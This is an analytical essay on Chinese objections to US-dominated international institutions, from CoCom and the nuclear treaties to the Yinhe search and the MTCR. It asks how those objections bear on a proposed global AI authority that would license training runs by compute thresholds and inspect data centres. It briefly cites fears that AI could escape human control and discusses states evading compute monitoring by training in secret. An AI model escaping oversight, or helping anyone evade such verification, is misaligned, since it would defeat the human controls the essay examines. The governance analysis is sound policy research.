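# Chinese critiques of US-dominated international institutions and their bearing on a global AI authority

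## What a global AI authority would be, and how a powerful state can control one

A global AI authority is a proposed intergovernmental agency that could set binding limits on AI development and check whether states comply. None exists, but researchers and some of the companies that build the most advanced systems have called for one, mainly because they fear that AI could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. Such an agency would have little reach without China, which is second only to the United States in AI. Chinese officials and scholars have long argued that existing international institutions serve American power. Their targets include the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, the groups of supplier states that restrict sales of sensitive goods, and the bodies that write technical standards. They call the underlying problem hegemony (*baquan*), meaning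 domination by a power that makes rules for others and exempts itself. Beijing's attitude to an AI authority would depend partly on how far the authority was open to the same complaint.

### What the agency would do

Most proposals start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage identifies access as a key ingredient. The agency would know where the biggest data centres are, much as the IAEA keeps track of enriched uranium, and could inspect them. The comparison has some force because inspectors can count chips even where they cannot judge software. Developers train leading AI models by running vast amounts of arithmetic on thousands of specialised chips. That computing power, or compute, is expensive and bulky,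 and few companies can supply it.

The most detailed recent version is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which holds that AI far smarter than people would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. Their draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. Below 10²² FLOP, a developer could train freely. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government would report the run in advance and open the code and data to the agency. Inspectors representing the United States and China, both physically present, would then have to approve the run in writing. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft forbids training except for uses, such as medicine, that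 the agency judges safe. That ceiling is about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from January 2025. The agency could also order a pause if a permitted run began to show worrying abilities.

The draft also covers hardware, because developers could otherwise evade licensing by training in secret. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁴ operations would take two years without a break. Governments would look for existing chips through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services, and would track new chips from the factory. Members would also restrict research into better training methods, because the compute needed for a given level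 of ability falls about threefold each year, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. A state caught pursuing superintelligence would face sanctions first and possibly sabotage later.

Scher and colleagues thought this would work if governments adopted it at once, but conceded that the political will was missing. Some of the tools are missing too. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international proposals depend on tools such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proofs of what a developer trained, none of which yet exists in a form that regulators could rely on. Until they do, verification requires inspectors on site. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes a precedent from arms control, in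 which thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. A government that signed the Berkeley draft would be agreeing to a similar arrangement at its data centres.

An AI cooperation body has much less power than a global AI authority. It offers dialogue, training and voluntary standards, but cannot bind or inspect its members. One example is the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together with companies and researchers. Another is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai the same month. A government can strongly support either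 body and still refuse to let foreign inspectors examine its chips.

Some proposals fall between the two. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote with his chief scientist in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that a few weeks later he called for a "US-led international forum" that would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow them. Even if the forum never carried out inspections, it would have power over its members because it could withhold the technology from those that broke the rules.

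### The channels of capture

Capture means control of an international organisation by one or a few of its members. In *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, Malis, Rosendorff and Smith collect the evidence for it at the World Bank and the IMF. The World Bank commits more money to governments aligned with the United States, and pays it out faster. The IMF attaches fewer and softer conditions to loans for countries that matter politically to Washington. Malis and colleagues treat this as the conventional view and note a recent challenge to it.

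A powerful state can control an international institution most visibly through its share of the votes. The IMF's largest decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16 per cent, has a blocking minority and can stop any of them alone. Formal votes are rare, but voting shares still matter because the chair looks for a "sense of the meeting" by adding up the votes behind each speaker. A state can also use its funding. When UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, the United States stopped paying its dues, which were about a fifth of the organisation's budget. Senior posts are another means of control, and every president the World Bank has appointed has been an American citizen.

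The government that hosts an institution has a say over who can attend its meetings. In 1988 Washington refused Yasser Arafat a visa to speak at the UN in New York, and the General Assembly moved to Geneva to hear him. Existing members can also keep rivals out if they control admission. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), ITER, the fusion project to which both the United States and China belong, admits new members only by unanimous consent. (Forethought calls this a rough note and drew much of it from conversations with language models, so it is only a guide to the rules.) Some members can also influence an agency through information, if it knows only what they choose to share. Under the Berkeley draft, the agency would send details of declared training runs to Washington and Beijing, while other governments would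 see sensitive material only if those two invited them to a discussion.

The last channel is control of a technology that the organisation or its members cannot do without. In June 2026, SiliconANGLE reports, Anthropic, a leading American AI company, temporarily withdrew two of its models because of a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access. An agency that used such models for monitoring would have lost them through a decision it had no part in. Chips raise the same problem on a larger scale. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Nvidia's designs account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute.

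A dominant state can also capture an institution without applying pressure, because staff learn which proposals will pass. In a mathematical model of this by Malis and colleagues, a secretariat proposes projects to one dominant state and a group of ordinary members, and wants only to get as many approved as it can. If the secretariat is poor at judging projects, the ordinary members have little reason to trust its advice, so it relies on the dominant state's votes and proposes weak projects which that state likes. As the staff become more expert, the ordinary members follow their advice more readily, and the dominant state gains less from its votes. Past a certain point it gains so little that it leaves. An organisation that needs every member to stay must therefore have staff who are only moderately competent. The ordinary members also do best when they give the dominant state a large but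 not overwhelming share of the votes.

The model concerns lending, and it leaves out any professional conscience the staff may have. But if it also applies to inspection, immature verification technology is a political problem as well as a technical one, because inspectors who cannot prove what a data centre has been doing will need the support of powerful states.

Voting rules involve a related trade-off. States readily join bodies that require unanimity, but those bodies then struggle to decide anything. Majority rule makes decisions easy, but a powerful state may stay away. According to Forethought, the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, did not adopt weighted voting, and the United States never joined. Scher and colleagues address this problem by giving the United States and China a veto each. The two countries would form the initial governing council, pay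 the regular budget, and appoint and dismiss the director. Neither could control the agency alone, but they could control it together, and Brazil or Indonesia could then fairly make the same complaint about both of them that China makes about the United States.

Other plans give the United States a central role. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency that would certify each country's AI rules, backed by an agreement that uncertified countries could not import advanced chips. The plan builds on existing chip export controls, and a project of the United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs. Even with impartial certifiers, the plan would be unbalanced, because the reward for joining would still come from the countries that control the chips. In May 2026, OpenAI suggested a US-led body with China as a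 member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

### What China brings, and what its absence would leave open

China's position is strongest in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, run and alter. Raschka (2026) compared models' scores on a common index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed American model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

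Other measurements show a larger gap. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier in April. CAISI and its British counterpart also tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of the model Raschka ranks first. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the latest leading models at tasks such as developing exploits for software flaws. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. These figures come from different models and tests, but all fall between three and nine months. American companies may also have stronger models that they have not released.

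The gap is wider in hardware. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15 per cent. Belfield's plan leans towards the view that a coalition in control of the chips might manage without Beijing, but 15 per cent is a lot to leave uninspected. Barnett, who also worked on the Berkeley draft, thinks in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments could handle a few small holdouts through pressure or the threat of force. Enough untracked hardware in states that refuse inspection would make the whole system unworkable.

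An agreement without China would also gain little time. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and Raschka's figure for public models suggests that it could now take half as long. Chinese models can also spread quickly once they are released. Barnett points out that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single small cluster can run it. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A dangerous model published in China would therefore soon be running in countries that had kept every rule. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have passed or neared a billion downloads, according to a press figure cited in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

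### How to read Chinese sources

Most of the evidence about what Beijing would accept is in Chinese texts, and these differ widely in authority. Xi Jinping's speeches and formal documents of the Communist Party's leadership carry the most. Lower officials repeat their phrases and do not contradict them, so a speech is good evidence of priorities and of the vocabulary that everyone else will have to use, but poor evidence of detail. Chatham House reports that at the launch of WAICO, Xi promised to prevent "new historical injustice in AI" and called for laws, technological monitoring and emergency response systems. Those words are broad enough to describe either an agency with inspectors or a training programme. Familiar terms may also have a different meaning in China. Chatham House reads "human control" of AI as meaning, in practice, control by Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration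 of China.

White papers from the State Council, China's central government, set out at length positions that the ministries have cleared. They usually have an official English version and are the best place to find how Beijing defines a term or justifies a policy. They are also advocacy for a foreign audience. They have no legal force, and governments don't disclose their fallback positions in them.

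The Foreign Ministry speaks more often and on narrower matters. A position paper submitted to the UN carries more weight than a spokesperson's reply at a press briefing, but both show China's public stance at the time. Neither can show whether the armed forces or the industrial ministries would open a data centre to inspection, because diplomats do not run data centres. Some statements contain very little. The ministry's summary after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 ran to one page, and *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes it as light on details.

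Comparing such texts with the other side's version helps prevent misreadings. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements after that visit. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue with China, while the State Council announced an "AI" dialogue. The American wording reflects President Trump's dislike of the term AI, but someone who read only that version might think Beijing had agreed to discuss machines smarter than people.

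How state media can be used as evidence depends on the type of article. When Xinhua, the official news agency, reports an agreement, as in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the report can be cited as the government's account. A feature or opinion column in a state newspaper shows which messages editors think acceptable or useful, but its factual claims need checking like anyone else's. For example, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between top Chinese and American models at around 3 per cent in October. On Raschka's index two months later, the best Chinese open-weight model scored 337 and the American leader 368, a gap of about 8 per cent.

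Chinese scholars speak only for themselves, though some advise ministries or work in institutes that belong to them. They can propose ideas that an official could not, and disagree with one another in print about what China should want. Their writing is the best guide to the options under discussion and the reasoning behind them, but a weak guide to what the leadership will choose. Censorship also limits what they can publish, so the absence of an argument does not prove that nobody holds it.

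Even the most authoritative Chinese text may not mention a decision that is still being made. In the summer of 2026, Beijing was promising developing countries better access to AI. At the same time, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Chatham House, its agencies were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Anything China has published therefore needs to be checked against what it has done when joining or founding institutions.

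## From embargo to arms-control membership, 1949–2004

The People's Republic of China, founded in October 1949, spent its first two decades outside most of the institutions it would later criticise. The defeated Nationalist government had retreated to Taiwan but kept China's seat at the United Nations and its Security Council veto. The General Assembly gave the seat to Beijing only in October 1971. Until then, other governments made rules about China without Beijing's vote. In May 1951, while Chinese troops were fighting UN forces in Korea, the Assembly recommended that all states stop selling China arms and strategic goods.

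The United States and its allies already coordinated such restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which had no treaty behind it. Diplomats and technical specialists met in Paris and agreed on lists of goods that their governments would not sell to the Soviet bloc. In 1952 they added a China Committee, ChinCom, with a longer list for China and North Korea. Under the extra restrictions, which became known as the "China differential", a British firm could sell some goods to Moscow but not to Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* attributes the difference to the committees' purposes, with CoCom preparing for a long competition with another superpower and ChinCom punishing China for its part in the Korean War.

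The embargo mainly changed whom China traded with. According to a review from the embargo years, carried by the New Statesman (2026), the Eastern bloc's share of Chinese trade rose from a quarter in 1950 to three-quarters in 1953. Total trade grew over the same period from about $1.2 billion to $3 billion, so trade with everyone else fell only from about $900 million to $750 million. British and Hong Kong exports to China fell more sharply, from $288 million in 1951 to $104 million in 1952.

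Washington went further than its allies and banned all American trade with China, but it could not make them keep the differential. The CIA recorded growing pressure inside ChinCom from 1954, mainly from Britain, Japan, France and West Germany, whose companies wanted the business. Those four, with Norway, Denmark and Portugal, also objected in principle to treating China more harshly than the Soviet Union. The differential ended in 1957. CoCom's members brought in a narrower one in 1969, when they held up licences for 42 items to hinder Chinese nuclear tests. Chinese writers can therefore fairly cite CoCom as a club of rich states that worked against China, though its history also shows that American allies would defy Washington when the restrictions cost them enough.

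### The charge of a nuclear monopoly

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of July 1963 was the first treaty that Beijing attacked as a superpower arrangement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but could continue them underground. China was fifteen months away from its first nuclear explosion, which would be in the atmosphere, whereas the three signatories had already learned what they needed from years of atmospheric tests.

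The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on the day of that explosion, called the treaty "a big fraud" meant to preserve the three powers' monopoly. It pointed out that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since signing. Beijing had also made a counter-proposal, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* summarises. All countries would destroy their nuclear weapons, starting by closing foreign military bases, creating nuclear-free zones and stopping all nuclear tests. Premier Zhou Enlai wrote to the world's heads of government to propose a conference on the plan.

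According to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*, the State Department dismissed the criticism as propaganda to distract from China's rejection of a treaty that most of the world welcomed. Both sides were partly right. The treaty did restrict newcomers more than the states that drafted it, but Beijing was demanding an end to all tests while preparing its own, and it could be confident that neither superpower would accept the plan. China never signed the treaty and continued to test in the atmosphere until 1980.

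The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was openly unequal. It allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being and required all other members to renounce them and accept inspection. Soviet documents discussed in the Wilson Center's *If one tightens the screw to the limit* show that Moscow designed it with Washington, over the objections of other communist governments. The People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, called the treaty a "nuclear fraud" in a commentary that Peking Review (1968) published in English. According to the IAEA, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against the treaty in the General Assembly, and twenty-one states abstained, including France, India and Brazil.

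Beijing denounced the nuclear monopoly during the 1960s, but the inequality of the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked in China's favour. The treaty defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which included China because it had tested its first in October 1964.

### What China joined and what inspectors could see

China began to join the arms-control institutions in the 1980s, after Deng Xiaoping had made economic growth the priority. (It took its seat at the IMF in 1980.)

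| Agreement or body | China's entry | What China accepted |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 1984 | Membership, and from 1989 inspection of civilian sites that it offers |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1992 | A duty not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate disarmament in good faith |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed 1993, ratified 1997 | Declaration of relevant sites, routine inspections and short-notice inspections on another member's demand |
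| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signed 1996, not ratified | A ban on all nuclear explosions, with on-site inspections once the treaty takes effect |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 2004 | Common guidelines for nuclear exports |

Nuclear inspections demand less of China than of states without nuclear weapons, which must place all their nuclear material under the International Atomic Energy Agency's supervision. China and the other four nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, and each has instead made a "voluntary offer" to the agency. Beijing gives the agency a list of civilian facilities, from which the agency chooses which to inspect, and Beijing can remove facilities from the list. In 2002 China became the first of the five to bring into force an additional protocol, which requires it to report more to the agency, chiefly about its nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear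 weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no privileged class of members. Inspectors routinely visit declared military sites and ordinary chemical plants, and China has many such plants. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The treaty organisation's executive council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. This is the most intrusive inspection duty that China has accepted.

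The United States did as much as China to soften the inspection duty in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Johnson (2009) recounts in *Unfinished Business* that Washington had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in 1984, possibly because it expected Moscow to refuse. When the Soviet Union agreed, American intelligence agencies and defence officials began to worry about their own secrets, and in 1991 Washington proposed a much slower and weaker procedure. China, India, Iran and Pakistan cautiously approved of that version, while several American allies opposed it. The final text restored short-notice inspections but let the inspected state shield equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so China did not have to show whether it would admit one.

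### The *Yinhe*

Six months after China signed the chemical convention, and almost four years before it took effect, American intelligence agencies concluded that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying two ingredients of poison gas to Iran. *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018) includes an account by John Tkacik, then the lead China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau. Officials thought the intelligence was "solid gold" and sent it straight to the president. They feared that Beijing would dispose of the evidence if warned, so they first asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether Chinese law would forbid the sale of such a chemical to Iran. The ministry replied that it would. Tkacik believed that the question went to Sha Zukang, who later represented China in the test-ban talks. The Americans waited until the ship had left China before making the accusation.

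Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the *Yinhe*'s manifest but could not reach the container's doors because the crew had packed the cargo too tightly. In Jakarta, American military attachés watched the ship during its twelve hours in port. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, US officials were quietly trying to persuade Beijing to recall the ship when China made the dispute public in early August and accused them of bullying. American warships and aircraft followed the ship. Gulf governments, under pressure from Washington, would not let it dock, and it waited in international waters for more than three weeks while water and fuel ran short. Chinese accounts add that the United States cut off the ship's satellite navigation, and state media later gave this as a reason for building BeiDou, China's own navigation system.

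Beijing at first refused to let anyone search a sovereign ship, but then agreed to a search at Dammam in Saudi Arabia, led by Saudi officials with Chinese and American teams present. The inspectors first opened the suspect container and found toys and ballpoint pens. They then searched the rest of the ship's 600 containers and found neither chemical. On 4 September the three governments signed a certificate confirming this result.

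China wanted a public apology and $13 million in damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. Washington agreed to neither, though the State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate". Some American officials insisted that the chemicals had been on board and that someone had unloaded or dumped them on the way. One told the newspaper that he did not care whether they had been there, only that people saw America act. Tkacik could never tell whether Beijing had planted the story as a trap or the episode was bad luck.

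The affair gave Beijing unusually good evidence for its complaint about hegemony. The United States had made the accusation, kept its sources secret and enforced its demand with warships, and it faced no penalty when the accusation failed. The search did not clear China of other charges, although Chinese officials encouraged people to think it did. Washington had just imposed trade sanctions over missile parts it believed China had sold to Pakistan, and China's official statements about the *Yinhe* used the same wording as its denials in the missile case. Tkacik called the search a Chinese propaganda coup but maintained that US agencies had plenty of evidence of Chinese arms sales to Iran.

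### Foreign intelligence and the vote on inspections

Negotiations on a comprehensive test ban opened in Geneva in January 1994, four months after the search at Dammam. The treaty would prohibit every nuclear explosion, and a worldwide network of sensors would monitor for violations. If the sensors picked up something suspicious, inspectors might have to visit the site. Governments disagreed about what evidence could justify a visit and how many of them would have to approve it.

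The argument over evidence concerned "national technical means", the satellites and other instruments with which a country watches its rivals. The American delegation wanted to use any information it had, including intercepted messages and reports from spies. It often cited Iraq, whose large secret nuclear programme was discovered only in 1991, after the Gulf War. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude all such material. Both said that false American intelligence had already harmed them, and Sha accused Washington of appointing itself the world's policeman. He also argued that such intelligence was bound to be selective, since its owner decides what to reveal. Many developing countries shared the worry because they could not check what a great power might show them.

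China proposed that the treaty organisation should have its own satellites. This would have directly addressed the complaint about unequal intelligence, but most delegations thought it far too expensive, and only Pakistan supported it. Delegations also disagreed about the centre that would process the sensor data. The United States wanted the centre to send out lists of events and leave the interpretation to governments. Few governments had the specialists to do this, so most would have depended on those that did. The American delegate coordinating this part of the talks presented the option closest to his government's view as the cheapest. Germany broke with the United States over the issue, and the centre ended up doing more of the analysis for its members.

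China was less supportive of equal treatment when Russia proposed extra monitoring stations near the nuclear powers' test sites. It objected that its site at Lop Nor was already more closely watched than the average place on earth. Johnson remarks that this ignored the nuclear powers' greater ability to carry out and hide tests compared with the average country. The United States settled the matter by agreeing to move one station closer to its own site in Nevada, while another in Kazakhstan moved closer to the Chinese border, which did not require China's explicit consent.

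In September 1995 China declared that it would not accept an inspection based on national technical means, a move Johnson calls a textbook case of hostage-taking. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, was equally firm in favour of using them, because he expected the Senate to reject a treaty that ignored US intelligence. The Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, took a position closer to Washington's. His text of June 1996 allowed governments to use their own technical information if they had obtained it consistently with generally recognised principles of international law, a phrase negotiators understood to exclude espionage. Ramaker also stated for the record that verification must rely on objective information and respect sovereignty.

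China got more of what it wanted on the vote needed to approve an inspection. Ramaker's draft had what delegates called a "green light" procedure, under which an inspection goes ahead only if the council votes for it, rather than the chemical convention's "red light", under which it goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. But the draft required only a simple majority of the 51-member council. Sha wanted two-thirds, or 34 votes, and said China would not sign without a change. He then negotiated directly with the Americans and settled for 30. According to Johnson, this was the only substantive amendment anyone obtained to the June text.

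The four extra votes made a practical difference. North America and Western Europe have ten seats on the council and Eastern Europe has seven. If all seventeen voted together, they would need nine more votes from Africa, Asia and Latin America for a simple majority, but thirteen under the agreed rule. To block an inspection, China would need 21 other members to withhold their support. The treaty also allows the council to penalise a government that makes a "frivolous or abusive" request, which no one could do to Washington over the *Yinhe*.

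Like China, India, Israel and Pakistan wanted inspections to be a last resort. Israel, normally close to the American position, feared that hostile neighbours would use them to get into its nuclear site at Dimona. According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, Sha still complained after the negotiations that the treaty contained no promise by the nuclear powers not to use their weapons first, and that it gave national intelligence the same standing as data from the treaty's own sensors.

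China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the first day it could, having carried out its last test in July. Neither China nor the United States, whose Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, has ratified it. The treaty takes effect only when all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear capabilities have ratified it, a condition that China had pressed for in a narrower form. In *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010), the Chinese Foreign Ministry still promised to promote ratification. Until the treaty takes effect, no council can order an inspection, so the rule Beijing bargained over has not yet been applied to it. Work on the sensors has gone ahead, however, and Global Times (2025) reported that the head of the treaty organisation had presented a certificate for a station in Kunming that detects low-frequency sound waves, a technology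 that China had at first wanted to leave out of the network.

### The suppliers' clubs

In May 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control regime. Such regimes, unlike most treaties, usually admit a new member only if all existing members agree. China's entry was controversial because three weeks earlier it had announced that it would build nuclear reactors in Pakistan, which the group's guidelines would have forbidden. Beijing maintained that the deal predated its membership. Zaborsky, in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, reports that this narrow reading angered many members. China later used a similar argument to justify two more reactors.

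The Missile Technology Control Regime was harder for China to join. The seven leading Western economies had founded it in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more, and Zaborsky notes that China was one of the countries they meant to keep such technology from. By the early 1990s China was also selling missiles and parts to Pakistan, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria. It promised in February 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines, but the United States imposed new sanctions the next year. According to a news report archived by Sikh Heritage Education (1993), a Chinese official named Liu responded that the promise had depended on the lifting of earlier sanctions and that China might have to reconsider it. In November 2000 China made another promise, and the State Department offered to discuss more launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets.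 The Congressional Research Service (2005) records that the United States blocked satellite exports again in September 2001, after a Chinese company transferred missile technology to Pakistan.

China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 2004. By June it had held two rounds of talks with the regime, and according to Rediff's *China ready to join MTCR to control missile proliferation* (2004), a Chinese spokesman said the chairman had promised "positive consideration". Beijing could point to some reforms. In May its commerce ministry had fined two companies for breaking missile export rules, the first such punishment it had made public (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2004). But a few weeks before the members met in Seoul in October, the United States imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies, one of them specifically for spreading missile technology.

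The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime did not admit China, and their public statement did not explain why. In Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004), an unnamed US official said the reason was that China's export controls and behavior fell short. "They're not there yet," the official said. China's Foreign Ministry had already responded to US sanctions by insisting that its laws against proliferation were firm and that the sanctions were wrong and would not help the two countries cooperate. The next year the members did not take up the application, again because they doubted how well China enforced its rules. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* still listed the application as under review in 2026. A Global Times account quoted in Colorado FSO's *China and the MTCR* (2021) mentions five rounds of dialogue and says that China used the regime's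 guidelines and control list when it wrote its own.

China had broken earlier promises, which was a strong reason to refuse it. Zaborsky still favoured admission because he thought exclusion gave Beijing less reason to stop selling missiles and left other governments knowing less about its programme. He also thought the regime had long since stopped applying a fixed standard. It had admitted countries that exported no missiles and others, such as Russia and Ukraine, that did not fully share the founders' aims, and entry had come to depend on political and commercial bargaining. Ten other applicants failed in the same year as China, which weakens any claim that the members singled it out. The procedure is easier to criticise than the result, because a single member can block an applicant indefinitely without giving a reason.

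China has also used a member's power to block applicants. In 2016 India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime while China's application was still pending. India also wanted to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but China, a member, withheld its consent on the ground that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

China has also remained outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, which Western governments and Russia set up in 1996 to coordinate exports of conventional arms and of civilian technology with military uses. The arrangement took over much of CoCom's work two years after CoCom closed. Members exchange information and agree on control lists by consensus, but each government decides what to license. China therefore has no say in lists that affect what it can buy, including some equipment covered by the chip controls that began in 2018.

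### Why China joined

Self-interest is enough to explain some of these decisions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave China a legal status that nearly every other country had to renounce, and by 1992 it had little reason to stay outside. The test ban is harder to explain that way. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would leave the Americans with a large lead in data. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, which summarises a report by the Chinese arms-control specialist Zou Yunhua, lists among the reasons for signing that China already had an effective nuclear force, wanted a peaceful setting for economic growth and wished to keep up with the trend towards arms reduction.

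Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, explains China's decision mainly by its concern for reputation. *Social States* (2008) examines cases in which China accepted limits on its power without much reward or threat, with the test ban as a main example. Johnston argues that Chinese leaders did not want to be seen wrecking a treaty that most of the world supported. He calls this social influence, and distinguishes it from persuasion, in which officials come to believe something new. The negotiations fit social influence better, since Sha's view of foreign intelligence hardly changed in two and a half years, yet China signed a treaty that allowed its use. But self-interest is difficult to rule out altogether, because China finished its last series of tests before signing.

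Ann Kent, an Australian scholar of China and international law, gives more weight to learning through membership. In *Beyond Compliance* (2007) she argues that years of work inside international organisations led China to redefine its interests and accept some limits on its sovereignty. She also separates compliance with a treaty's rules from cooperation with its wider purpose. The Pakistani reactors illustrate the difference, since Beijing had a legal argument for building them but still defeated part of the purpose of the suppliers' group. The spread of trained arms-control specialists in Chinese ministries supports Kent's account, but those specialists also made China better at defending its old positions.

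Bargaining explains the missile promises best. Beijing made them conditional on the lifting of sanctions, and Washington made satellite launches conditional on them. China also kept them less reliably than its other promises. One reason may be that each side could blame the other for breaking the bargain, and no neutral body could decide who was right. Another is that missile sales earned money for powerful state companies, whereas giving up nuclear tests hurt fewer influential people.

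These explanations come from a period when China was weaker and wanted to join institutions that others ran. Johnston's study stops in 2000, and when Kent's book appeared, China's economy was about a quarter the size of America's. Concern for reputation may matter less now that Beijing can found its own organisations, and so may the promise of access to American technology as Chinese companies learn to replace it.

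## Technical standards and internet governance, from 2003

Unlike export controls, which limit what Chinese companies can buy, technical standards affect what they can sell and how much they must pay others for the right to sell it. A standard is an agreed specification, such as the thickness of a bank card or the method a wireless router uses to verify a laptop's identity. Companies are usually free to ignore a standard, but their products may then not work with those of other companies.

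Standards give power to the companies and countries that shape them. If a standard requires a patented method, every manufacturer needs a licence from the patent's owner. In the early 2000s Chinese factories made most of the world's DVD players and owed foreign patent holders several dollars on each. Standards also affect access to markets. Under World Trade Organization rules, which China accepted in December 2001, governments must base compulsory product requirements on international standards where suitable ones exist. A government that imposes its own design on importers therefore risks a trade complaint, unless it has first persuaded an international body to adopt that design.

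Early engineering choices matter too, because later products have to build on them. InformationWeek gives the example of GSM, the mobile-phone standard that Europe promoted in the 1980s and that helped turn Ericsson and Nokia into global companies. According to a Chinese saying quoted in Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*, third-tier companies make products, second-tier companies make technology and first-tier companies make standards.

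The main standards bodies differ in who votes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have one member body per country, each with one vote. The American member, ANSI, is a private organisation, while China's is a government agency. A draft ISO standard needs approval from at least 75 per cent of the members that vote, according to ISO (2025). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency, so governments are its full members. Companies can join its technical work, and its study groups normally act only by consensus. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is an American professional association with about 460,000 members worldwide. In many of its working groups, including 802.11, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, engineers vote as individuals.

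### WAPI

By 2001 researchers had shown how to crack the encryption on early Wi-Fi networks, and the IEEE began work on a replacement called 802.11i. China developed its own replacement, WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). In December 2003 it decided to make WAPI compulsory for wireless networks in China from 1 June 2004.

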